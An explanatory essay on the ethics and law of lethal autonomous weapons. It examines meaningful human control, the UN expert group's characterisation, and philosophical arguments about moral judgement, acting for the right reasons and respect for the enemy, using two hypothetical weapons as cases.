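# Meaningful human control and human agency as grounds for opposing lethal autonomous weapons

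## What an autonomous weapon decides and what people still decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The most common definition comes from a directive that the United States Department of Defense issued in 2012, according to *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University. Some weapons close to this description are older, such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that has engaged incoming missiles without operator input since 1980 (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Such guns fire mostly at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning now lets engineers build weapons for a wider range of targets and surroundings.

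Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Some objections concern error, because a machine may mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher, or a civilian for a soldier. Another objection would remain even if the machines stopped making mistakes. On this view, a decision to kill belongs to someone who can judge, deliberate and hold back, so people must keep *meaningful human control* over such weapons. The term means whatever degree and kind of control over the use of force morality or law requires, and advocates of the idea disagree about how much that is. The weapons take over less from people than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. According to Sari, the usual working assumption is that people, not the weapons, define the sets of targets beforehand.

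### Two hypothetical weapons

Specialists often reason from worked cases, and *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Lopez Conte, 2026) collects them for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Two hypothetical weapons illustrate most of the important issues in the moral debate.

The first is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. This one attacks active air-defence radars and resembles the Harpy, a real weapon made by Israel Aerospace Industries that Sari describes. Before launch, the crew sets the search area and loads a library of the signals that hostile radars emit. That library is the weapon's *target profile*, the set of sensor readings that it treats as a target. Once over the area, the munition compares each signal it detects with the library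 and dives if it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack. The crew need not know where any radar is, or whether there is one in the area.

The second weapon is a small drone with a camera and an explosive charge that targets people carrying rifles. Its operators release it over a few square kilometres of countryside. The software looks for a human figure holding an object shaped like a rifle, and the drone flies into the first one it finds. The weapon that attacks radars may well kill their crews too, but only as a side effect of destroying equipment, whereas this drone is meant to hit people.

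### From the aim to the strike

In a modern armed force, an attack comes at the end of a long administrative process. In NATO's process, which Sari describes in detail, the alliance's governing council approves the kinds of target that staff may consider. Intelligence staff find candidates and test how reliable the information about them is. Reviewers check whether each candidate is a lawful target, and the commander ranks and approves those that pass. Before firing, the crew must confirm that the target in front of it is the one on the list. When a target turns up without warning, a small team often runs through the same checks in quick succession.

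An autonomous weapon takes over the last stages of an attack. People choose an aim, such as clearing a corridor for aircraft. They set the target profile, including how close a match must be, and launch the weapon into an area. The weapon then identifies candidates by comparing sensor readings with the profile, selects one, and strikes it. Military writers classify weapons by the operator's part in these last stages, and Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the usual definitions. With an in-the-loop system, the operator decides in real time whether to apply force. With an on-the-loop system, the operator stands by and can override the weapon. An out-of-the-loop system has no operator after deployment.

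| Stage | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the aim | Person | Person | Person |
| Setting the target profile | Person | Person | Person |
| Launching | Person | Person | Person |
| Identifying | Machine or person | Machine, while a person watches | Machine |
| Selecting | Person decides | Machine, unless a person overrides it | Machine |
| Striking | On a person's command | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |

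Engineers could build the rifle hunter in any of the three ways. In the first, the drone sends back a picture of an armed figure and waits for the operator to order the attack. In the second, it sends the picture and attacks after ten seconds unless the operator cancels. In the third, the operator learns of the strike afterwards. The second and third drones are both autonomous, because they attack if the person does nothing. The three labels are rough, and states have not agreed on them as legal classes. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out that the real degree of control depends on the design, on how a force deploys the weapon and on whether the operator can intervene before the strike. Ten seconds gives an operator with a clear picture more control than an operator with forty drones on the screen.

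Calling a weapon "autonomous" does not imply that it has free will or that it necessarily uses artificial intelligence. Leveringhaus concedes that the boundary between automated and autonomous machines is fluid. His rule of thumb is that an autonomous system responds more flexibly to its surroundings and has more leeway in how it carries out its orders, which makes it harder to predict. If a crew sends an autonomous weapon to destroy enemy tanks, the weapon will attack only things it classes as tanks, but the crew can hardly predict which tank it will attack, or where or when. Landmines are at the far automated end. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, an analyst quoted in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, calls the anti-personnel mine autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Sari would exclude mines because they react to pressure or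 proximity and do not compare possible targets. The radar hunter does search and compare, though by one simple feature. The rifle hunter works from learned images, and its makers would find it much harder to say in advance what it will classify as a rifle.

### Macro-choice and micro-choice

The *macro-choice* is the human decision to send a weapon against a category of targets. The *micro-choice* is the machine's selection of one target within that category. Sari makes the same distinction without using these terms when discussing the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with automatic target recognition. If a force used such a weapon to search an area for several kinds of target, people would approve the classes of object, build the profiles, and set the required certainty and the priorities. The machine would detect candidates, classify each one, rank those that qualified and commit to an attack.

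The division between what a weapon decides and what people decide depends on how people use the weapon as well as on its hardware. In the bomb's standard use, a pilot assigns a particular target to each bomb before release. According to the manufacturer, the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the bomb may turn to another object when it cannot find its assigned target. The macro-choice can also be broad or narrow. "Any armed person in this province" leaves far more to the micro-choice than "any radar of this type on this ridge before noon."

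A defender of autonomous weapons can say that the macro-choice is already the decision to kill, and that the machine only carries it out, as a shell carries out a gunner's decision. An opponent can reply that nobody decided to kill *this* person. The law partly supports the opponent. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular object under attack. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object on the sensor is a launcher. He concludes that people cannot fully meet the duty when they activate the weapon. On his reading, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) instead holds that the operator must complete the verification before launch. If the ICRC is right, a crew that does not know what its weapon will find would have serious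 difficulty meeting the duty.

### The working characterisation at the United Nations

States have discussed these weapons mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus and has rewritten its description of the weapons many times. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening. The draft also made clear that a weapon can still fit this description when a person has set the parameters of the target, which is a macro-choice in the terms above.

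The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Sari quotes the main sentence of its paragraph 25 in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). That sentence keeps the three verbs, but the system is now one that "is capable of" performing them, in a way that results in loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said shortly before the adoption that the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its design purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The adopted sentence supports his reading, so a manufacturer who sells a gun for supervised use cannot take it outside the description if the gun can also find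 and fire on targets unsupervised. Sari sees a problem with this breadth: a sensor somewhere in a military network might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could feed into an attack.

In den Bosch also explained an exception for attacks in which people determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". He meant a group they have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. The exception does not apply if they name only a category and the system determines which members to attack. The description therefore covers the radar hunter but not a missile fired at a radar that the crew has already located. However, if a crew has watched a patrol all morning and sends the rifle hunter after it, the drone seems to fall outside the description, even if its software picks which soldier dies.

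A reported strike in Ukraine shows how hard it can be to separate what people decided from what software decided. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to a *New York Times* investigation reported by Outlook India, operators directed the drone towards the station and software then chose the specific target, apparently propane tanks. One could equally say that the operators chose the station as the target and left the software to find the point of impact, or that they chose only a place and the software found a target there.

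The description is still provisional. A News reports that in November 2026 the treaty's Review Conference gave the expert group a further mandate for 2027 and 2028 but did not decide whether the result will be binding. The same report contains wording on human control and judgement, which states disputed separately.

### Who may be attacked, and at what cost to others

The moral debate takes its vocabulary from just-war theory, mostly from the part about conduct in war. Leveringhaus follows Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in which the enemy may intentionally kill *combatants*, typically soldiers, but not non-combatants. A person is *liable to attack* if an attack would not wrong them. On Walzer's view, combatants on both sides are liable while the fighting lasts. Some of his critics tie liability to a person's responsibility for an unjust threat, which could protect a soldier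 who fights for a just cause.

Two rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, recur throughout the debate. Under *distinction*, attackers must direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians as such. Under *proportionality*, they must not launch an attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

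The two invented weapons fare differently under these rules. A hostile air-defence radar is a military object by its nature, and the radar hunter identifies it by the emission that defines the category. Carrying a rifle is only a proxy for being a combatant, because farmers and policemen carry rifles, a soldier may still be holding one while trying to surrender, and many combatants carry none. Proportionality is a problem for both weapons. Sari points out that nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm without knowing where the target is and what surrounds it. The radar hunter's crew does not know whether the radar is in a desert or beside a clinic. The crew can reduce this difficulty by choosing an empty search area, but they are then judging a region in advance.

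### Objections that better technology could remove

Most of the complaints just made against the rifle hunter are *contingent*, meaning that they depend on how well the machine works. Engineers could in theory answer them with better sensors and software. An objection *in principle* would hold however well the machine worked. To tell the two apart, philosophers often imagine a weapon that identifies its targets perfectly and ask whether anything is still wrong with using it.

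Leveringhaus admits that this assumption is unrealistic. He thinks that a machine can distinguish a human being from an object very reliably, but that no present machine can determine whether a person is a combatant, and he finds it hard to see how any machine ever could. He makes the assumption anyway, as a "necessary philosophical abstraction", because if the rifle hunter sometimes kills shepherds, those deaths are enough to explain why its use is wrong, and we cannot learn from the case whether a machine should make the micro-choice. The assumption is also useful tactically. The main moral argument for autonomous weapons is that they would obey the rules of war more strictly than soldiers do and so reduce suffering, and an opponent who relies on the machines' errors has a weaker case each time the machines improve.

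The imagined weapon must also be assumed to respect proportionality, because a drone that never mistook a civilian for a combatant could still blow up a combatant in a crowded market. Some objections are also hard to sort. Unpredictability may be more than an engineering fault, because on Leveringhaus's rule of thumb it comes with the flexibility that makes a weapon autonomous, and a designer who removed all of it might be left with an automated weapon. Leveringhaus concludes that autonomous weapons are at present problematic because they are hard to predict, but that the arguments he surveys, including his own about the human power to refrain from killing, do not show them to be morally repugnant. That contingent objection may be reason enough for a government deciding what to buy this year to refuse them.

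Suppose the radar hunter only destroys hostile radars, and the rifle hunter only kills enemy combatants who are liable to attack, without excessive harm to anyone else. Someone who still objects to both has to explain what is wrong with a machine making the micro-choice at all. Someone who objects only to the rifle hunter needs a reason that applies to people who are targeted but not to the crew who die when their radar is destroyed.

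## The argument that a decision to kill requires moral judgement

One common answer is that choosing whom to kill takes moral judgement, which no machine has. This is an objection in principle, so it covers even a perfect rifle hunter. The argument has four steps:

1. Killing a person in war is permissible only if someone has judged that this killing, in these circumstances, is justified.
2. That judgement requires moral deliberation: weighing the reasons for and against the killing, and being ready to hold back.
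3. Machines cannot deliberate morally.
4. Therefore nobody may leave the decision to kill to a machine.

The conclusion follows only if the macro-choice, the commander's decision to launch, does not already contain the judgement that the killing requires. Some critics say that this decision is all the judgement morality demands. Others doubt the premise that machines cannot deliberate morally.

### Asaro, Heyns and Human Rights Watch

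Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, defends the strictest version of this argument. Asaro, a philosopher of technology, helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which has called since 2009 for talks on prohibiting such weapons. He argues that states and individuals have a duty not to let a machine initiate lethal force unless a human being has determined, "in each and every case", that the force is morally and legally legitimate. He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all, and his answer to the moral question does not depend on the machine's performance. Even if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have the soldier treat its output as advice and still make the decision.

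Asaro supports this view mainly by comparing lethal decisions to court decisions. He argues that the right to due process is essentially a right to question the rules and whether they fit the case, and to appeal to human understanding. A program that replaced the judge and jury would remove that right even if its verdicts were accurate. He applies the same reasoning to armies, where a commander may delegate authority only to another responsible human being and must then supervise that person.

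The comparison is strained, because an enemy soldier gets no hearing or appeal from a human attacker either. Asaro can still insist that someone on the attacking side must consider a life before taking it. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, rejects Asaro's view even for the law itself. He argues that the values behind the rule of law require letting machines formulate, administer and enforce the law, including by implication the law of war. Kahn (2022), who calls Asaro's conclusion "Prohibitionism", grants that its premises are intuitive but takes a different approach.

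Asaro also calls human involvement necessary but not sufficient. Someone who watches a list of targets scroll past and presses a button to approve each one may be "no better than an automaton" if they lack the time, training or information to deliberate.

Christof Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) brought the argument before the United Nations Human Rights Council. Heyns supposes that autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war and would, on average, save lives. He asks whether letting them decide whom to kill is still inherently wrong, even when the target is an enemy fighter. If it is, he writes, no other consideration can justify using them. His reason is that a human being has to take the decision and "internalize" the cost of each life lost. For Heyns, deliberation is partly a way of bearing responsibility for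 a death, and a machine that reached the same verdict would not bear that responsibility. He adds that people mostly use machines for decisions that need mechanical observation, such as line calls in sport, and keep value judgements with serious consequences, such as court rulings, for themselves.

Heyns's recommendations are more cautious than this reasoning suggests. He called for national moratoria until states agreed on an international framework, and said that those who want to deploy the weapons must prove that specific uses should be permitted. Someone convinced that all such killing is inherently wrong would have no reason to allow for such proof.

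Human Rights Watch (2012), announcing its report *Losing Humanity*, called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons because of the danger to civilians. It argued that the weapons would lack human qualities that provide legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians, and that obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law as a deterrent. In this version of the argument, human judgement is valuable because it protects people. If the imagined rifle hunter never harms a civilian, human judgement adds little protection and the case for a ban needs other support, though Asaro and Heyns would still object to the death of the enemy soldier.

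### What someone has to judge

The proportionality rule illustrates this judgement most clearly. Suppose the radar hunter has found a hostile radar next to a clinic. Somebody has to estimate the likely harm. If there is a three-in-ten chance that the blast will bring down the waiting room and kill the ten people inside, the expected number of deaths is 0.3 × 10 = 3. A computer can do this calculation, and with good sensors it might estimate the figures better than an officer could.

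The next factor is the military advantage of destroying the radar. Heyns points out that a target's value changes constantly during a conflict. Destroying the radar could save hundreds of soldiers if aircraft must fly past it tonight to relieve a surrounded garrison, but would achieve little if the front moved on yesterday.

Someone then has to compare three expected deaths with a safer route for aircraft, and the two have no common unit. Lawyers explain the rule with phrases such as "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander". Heyns leaves open whether anyone could translate these into a computer program. He concedes that people, too, attack based on a flawed understanding of the situation.

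A programmer can specify in advance how many civilian deaths a target would justify, for example by instructing the weapon to attack a radar of a given priority if the expected number is below four. The weapon would apply that number correctly, but a person would have to choose it without knowing about the clinic or the garrison. Asaro goes further and argues that the values being weighed are not fixed beforehand, because people partly set them by making judgements of this kind. On his reading, the law imposes a duty to consider the loss of life but does not prescribe a calculation. Heyns mentions a compromise that some experts favour, in which commanders would, at least initially, assess proportionality and leave other tasks to the machine. The radar hunter's commander could make only a rough assessment without knowing where the radar is.

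Telling combatants from civilians also takes interpretation. Asaro uses the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. To count as direct participation, an act must be likely to cause military harm, or harm to protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, and the person must intend it to help one side in the conflict and hurt another.

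The rifle-hunting drone might find a farmer shooting at a group of men. If he is shooting at soldiers on behalf of their enemy, he has probably lost his protection from attack, but he keeps it if the men are robbers attacking his family. The drone's camera might record the same picture in both cases.

However, a machine would misclassify the farmer only if it could not detect his purpose. The clinic better tests the argument in principle, because even a machine with all the facts would need a standard for how much harm is excessive.

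### Whether rules can replace the judgement

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from doing anything that its programmed version of the law of war prohibits. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published what is called the *anti-codifiability* argument against the hope behind such proposals.

The argument starts from the claim that codifying morality would require a set of rules so complete that a person with no moral sense could apply them and get the right answer in any situation. Many moral philosophers doubt that such a set exists. Particularists believe that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another, so no principle holds in every case. Other philosophers accept general principles but say that people need sensitivity and imagination to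 see which one applies. Even John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, held that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions.

The next premise is that a machine can only follow rules. If moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, a machine cannot exercise it. And if killing in war requires moral judgement, an autonomous weapon will sometimes make moral mistakes even when it has the facts right. The three philosophers thought this was a strong reason not to use such weapons, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it. Their paper also contains a separate argument, about acting for the right reasons, that does not depend on whether morality can be reduced to rules.

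The ban on attacking soldiers who surrender shows why rules cannot cover every case. A programmer might program a drone to hold fire if a person has dropped their weapon and raised both hands. But one soldier might drop his rifle and be unable to lift a wounded arm, and another might raise his hands while a comrade behind him keeps shooting. The programmer can write an exception for each, but other cases will arise that neither covers.

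Kevin Schieman argues in *LAWS and the Law* that following abstract rules is itself much harder than it looks, because there are many kinds of rules, the meaning of their terms varies, and applying them can require reasoning over everything the agent knows. He presents these difficulties as an ambitious research agenda for people who want to build machines that meet even a modest standard of legal compliance. His argument gives some support to the claim that a list of rules is not enough, but it does not rule out a machine that does better.

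The argument's weakest step is the claim that machines only follow rules, because it is ambiguous. A neural network follows rules in the sense that a program fixes every addition and multiplication it performs, but nobody has to write moral rules into it. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, and engineers cannot simply read a list of principles off the trained network.

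Philosophers who reject codification deny that there is a complete and usable list of *moral* rules. It does not follow that no computation could produce good moral verdicts. That much stronger claim would need its own defence, since human brains presumably obey physical laws too. Many of these philosophers think that people learn to judge through upbringing and exposure to cases, which resembles training a neural network more than writing a program.

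Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, distinguishes acting autonomously from having autonomy, and denies that learning gives a weapon the latter. He argues that a weapon remains bound by the framework its makers gave it, however many layers of learned behaviour lie between them, and cannot step back and reject it. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for what the weapon does, but it leaves open how good the weapon's decisions might be. Bellaby adds that a machine that did have autonomy could disagree with its instructions, which would make it too unpredictable to be of any real military use.

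### Evidence from language models

Researchers can use large language models, the learned systems behind chatbots, to test moral verdicts that nobody wrote out as rules. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from *The Ethicist*, an advice column in the *New York Times*. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The result is impressive, but the study measured how the advice struck readers, and fluent writing may have raised the ratings.

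Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) reported less favourable results in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, which compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against moral rules, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. A follow-up experiment found that most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so a model could approve of an act or reject it depending on the wording. The human participants did not show this bias. The researchers traced both biases to the additional training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so different training might remove them. The models in both studies are also much less capable than the strongest ones of late 2026.

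A system may match human verdicts without making moral judgements. Julia Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is reaching those answers by responding to morally relevant considerations. The distinction is hard to test because a model can closely imitate moral reasoning without engaging in it.

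Suppose, though, that a model could perfectly predict what a reasonable commander would decide, including in the case of the clinic. Someone who values judgement because it protects civilians, as in Human Rights Watch's argument, would have little reason to ask for more. If the law's standard is what a reasonable commander would conclude, the model's verdicts would always meet it. Asaro would still object because he wants someone to consider the lives at stake, which a model doesn't do by predicting what a considerate person would conclude.

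Experiments can narrow the gap between the two. The verdict should be harder to justify if the clinic has fifty patients instead of ten, and it should stay the same if a researcher only rewords the question. Passing thousands of varied tests like these would be some evidence that a system was weighing the right things. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such a system would also understand why the patients matter, and better scores will not settle that question.

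A chatbot's success would tell us little about the rifle-hunting drone, because nothing in the drone's software represents a reason to spare anyone. The premise that machines cannot deliberate morally is true of that drone, but it has not been shown to hold for all machines that could be built.

### Whether the weapon decides anything

Other critics reject the debate about machine judgement because they think the weapon makes no decision that could call for judgement. Leveringhaus (2013) takes this position in *Much Ado About Killer Robots*. He accepts that an autonomous weapon has a limited kind of agency, *artificial agency*, because it senses its surroundings and adjusts its behaviour to them. But he argues that it is not a moral agent, because nobody would be justified in praising or blaming it for what it does. He therefore dismisses the question of whether robots may kill people as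 irrelevant, and asks instead whether people may use robots to destroy particular targets.

Leveringhaus added that soldiers do not choose their own targets either, because they act under orders. The comparison works better for the macro-choice than for the micro-choice. A commander may order a rifleman to clear a village, but the rifleman still has to decide whether to shoot a particular person he finds there.

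Ten years later the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller developed the objection at length in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He criticises, among other things, a 2016 passage in which Heyns wrote that a human should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force. Heller replies that critics who say this treat the weapon as if it chose like a person, when it only executes a targeting rule. Such a rule might be to fire when a camera image matches a stored image with a probability above 95 per cent and otherwise to keep searching. In Heller's view, the people who wrote or activated the rule have decided to kill, even though they cannot know in advance every target that will satisfy it.

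In a 2018 paper that Heller quotes, the ICRC suggests that a user who does not know exactly what, where or when a weapon will attack is not applying an intention to each specific attack. The ICRC raises this worry without saying that machines decide.

Heller answers with a list of accepted weapons and tactics that share this feature. Navies have used the Mark 46 torpedo since the early 1960s. When a helicopter crew fires one after a sonar contact, the torpedo seeks any submarine in range. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from the Cold War, waited for the sound of a Soviet submarine and then launched a torpedo at it. Soldiers practise "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at a suspected position to make the enemy move or shoot back. They also spread fire over an area without knowing exactly where in it the enemy is.

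These examples weaken the argument more than the point about the word "decide" does, because they challenge the premise that someone must judge each particular killing. If that premise is true, the helicopter crew may have acted wrongly for decades. Asaro acknowledges that mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences are precursors of autonomous weapons, and he leaves treaty negotiators to debate borderline cases such as missile defences. This is sensible diplomacy, but it is hard to reconcile with a principle that is supposed to govern every use of lethal force.

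An opponent might answer that the torpedo is different because few civilians travel by submarine, whereas many people carry rifles. But that difference only affects the risk of mistakes, and the imagined perfect weapon makes none. Heller also complains that anyone who objects on principle must reject autonomous weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, as he expects they eventually will. Asaro's proposal to use the more accurate machine as an adviser would reduce the additional civilian deaths, but only where a person has time to take the advice and usually follows it when it is right.

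Schwarz and Renic replied to Heller in a 2025 symposium on his article. They agree that machines do not decide as humans do, but deny that the critics' case requires them to. They are concerned that the machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement, which changes what is left for people to decide. Someone who sets parameters in advance, without knowing exactly what the system will do, makes a different decision from someone who chooses to kill in the moment.

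They also think Heller's naval examples are poor comparisons, because the systems that most worry critics will use artificial intelligence to identify targets on a much broader set of parameters. They argue that in reconnaissance by fire, a soldier who shoots at a suspected position may not know who is there but understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it.

They are right about the change, since the rifle hunter's commander makes only the macro-choice, which is something like a policy. But the commander also understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for the policy, much as the soldier can for his shots. The reply must therefore also explain why deciding on a policy is morally worse than deciding about a person.

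Skerker, Purves and Jenkins raise a similar doubt in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, although two of them had co-written the anti-codifiability argument. They ask whether principled concerns about autonomous weapons are distinct from those about human-guided long-distance weapons. They also question whether a weapon could break the relationship between its target and the person who deployed it, unless the weapon were a full moral agent.

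One difference between the policy and the particular decision is that a commander who judges at launch cannot take account of anything that happens afterwards, such as patients arriving at the clinic. This matters little if the area is empty and the weapon searches for two minutes, but a lot if it searches a province for a week. On this view a person can judge a killing more or less fully, and the helicopter crew with a sonar contact judges it more fully than the commander of the rifle hunter. Asaro could not accept that such judgement comes in degrees, because he requires an informed and considered human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force.

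## Acting for the right reasons and respecting the person killed

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that there would be a reason not to use the rifle hunter even if it attacked exactly the people whom a wise and well-informed officer would attack. Their anti-codifiability argument depends on machines making moral mistakes. In their second argument, they grant that the machine always picks a permissible target, but object that it does not kill for the right reasons, because it has no reasons at all.

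### Soldiers with bad motives and soldiers with none

The argument rests on two imaginary soldiers. The first hates an ethnic group and has long wanted to murder its members. When a state whose people mostly belong to that group invades his country, he eagerly enlists and kills scores of the invaders. He attacks only combatants and never causes excessive harm to civilians, so a decent soldier could have carried out each of his killings in the same defensive war. Purves and colleagues still find it morally troubling to send him to fight. Since his targets and methods are permissible, his reasons must be what makes it troubling.

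The second soldier is a sociopath. He does not enjoy hurting people, but he never sees the fact that an act will hurt someone as a reason against it. Perhaps he enlisted because he likes following orders. He too obeys the rules of war, and the three philosophers expect us to object to deploying him as well. He feels no hatred that could explain the objection, but he has no moral reason for anything he does.

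An autonomous weapon lacks even the sociopath's reasons. On one common account, an agent acts for a reason when it acts from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. A soldier, for example, might shoot an attacker because he wants to protect a village and believes that shooting will do so. On another account, the agent has to treat some fact as counting in favour of the act. Both accounts require mental states, which the philosophers think probably require consciousness. The rifle hunter compares a camera image with a profile and dives, without any desire to protect the village. If the sociopath's indifference is a reason not to send him, the drone's lack of any motive seems to be a reason not to send it.

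As with their first argument, Purves and colleagues allow that large enough benefits could outweigh this objection. They also admit that some sociopaths already serve in armies because recruiters find it hard to screen them out. They reply that foreseeing that a few will serve is different from adopting a national policy of fighting with large numbers of them, and they see buying an autonomous force as adopting such a policy.

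The racist's killings express contempt for his victims, but a machine feels no contempt, so the objection to machines has to rest on the case of the sociopath. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, doubts that it can. Readers know that a real sociopath would probably commit an atrocity sooner or later, and Zając thinks this still influences their intuitions even when a philosopher tells them to assume that he never will. He also separates the value of an act from what it reveals about the person who does it. Killing an invader protects the country equally well whoever does it. The sociopath earns no credit for the killing and reveals a disturbing character, which a drone doesn't have, but the only advice anyone could give him is to keep doing the same thing and feel differently about it.

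Just-war theory gives Purves and colleagues some support, because it has long required rulers who go to war to have a right intention, and Augustine asked the same of soldiers. Zając replies that a ruler's motive makes a visible difference, since a real humanitarian intervention usually looks different from a show of force. But a sniper who shoots a war criminal to stop him hurting a civilian fires the same shot whether he acts from mercy or cruelty.

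The argument can also count against human soldiers, because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), therefore prefers such machines to ordinary troops, who are likely but not certain to act well. In a unit where eight soldiers in ten kill for good reasons and two kill from hatred, machines would replace all ten killings with ones that have no motive. Judged on motives alone, this is an improvement only if, compared with having no motive, hatred makes a killing worse by more than four times as much as a good motive makes it better. The required ratio rises with the share of well-motivated soldiers, so Young needs bad motives to matter much more than good ones. This is plausible if respectable motives merely make a killing acceptable and hatred makes it vile. Young adds that machines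 might be preferable even to ideal troops if the machines preserved more lives.

Purves and Jenkins later accepted in their paper with Michael Skerker that the objection "cuts both ways" and that its success depends on why soldiers actually kill. Simpson (2024) goes further in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* and calls the argument unsound.

### Whose reasons count

An avalanche that buries an invading platoon has no reasons for doing so, but it wrongs nobody. If the defenders trigger it deliberately, we judge them by their reasons, and it does not matter that the avalanche has none. Purves and colleagues can reach their conclusion only if they show that an autonomous weapon's lack of reasons matters even when the people who use it have good ones.

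Michael Robillard takes a view similar to Heller's in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. As Skerker and colleagues summarise it, the weapon only carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it earlier, so the reasons for the killing are those people's reasons. The title of his *New York Times* article, *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us*, expresses the same idea. On this view, we could object if the programmer were racist, but a conscientious programmer would supply the reasons that Purves and colleagues say are missing.

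Skerker, Purves and Jenkins reply that a soldier has a moral relationship with the enemies who decide to use a weapon but not with its designers. If designers counted as the attackers, the enemy could permissibly kill a retired engineer for helping to design an aircraft thirty years ago. This is a good reason not to treat programmers as combatants, but it does not refute most of Robillard's point. He can say that the commander who launches the weapon adopts the conditional order and supplies the reasons. The commander of the rifle hunter, for example, may want to defend a town and believe that the armed men on the ridge are about to shell it.

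Learning systems complicate this view because nobody wrote down the conditions that a trained network applies. Skerker and colleagues leave open whether machine learning could produce decisions that are really distinct from what the engineers programmed. Zając similarly thinks that a simple rule-driven weapon can serve as a "transmission belt" for its programmers' intentions, but that a machine that works out for itself how to maximise some value may be too independent for that. Even so, he would count such a machine's conduct as pursuing a goal such as protecting civilians if nobody could distinguish it from real pursuit of that goal.

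The commander's reasons, though, are about armed men on the ridge in general and include no reason for killing the particular man the software selects. Anyone who thinks this gap matters needs to explain what an attacker owes to the individual who dies.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow (2016), a philosopher at Monash University, offers such an account in *Robots and respect*. He concedes more to the weapons' defenders than most opponents do, accepting that machines might reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones in restricted settings, such as combat against submarines, aircraft or tanks. He looks for an objection that would apply even there.

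Sparrow draws on Thomas Nagel's essay *War and Massacre* (1972), which argues that whatever people intentionally do to someone must be "aimed at him as a subject", so that he could recognise himself as the one it is meant for. Hostility can meet this condition. A soldier who shoots an enemy for fighting responds to what the enemy is doing, and a soldier who spares a civilian responds to the fact that she is not fighting. Sparrow thinks the rule of distinction expresses this relationship between persons. When a machine selects the target, the relationship seems to be missing, because in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether that person lives or dies.

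Sparrow then raises the main difficulty with his argument, which is that it treats the robot as the killer when the robot may be only a tool that an officer uses to kill. In that case the relationship is between the officer and the people who die. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does a missile officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When a soldier lays a mine, the victim's identity is not yet determined. Sparrow concludes that neither kind of anonymity rules out a relationship of respect.

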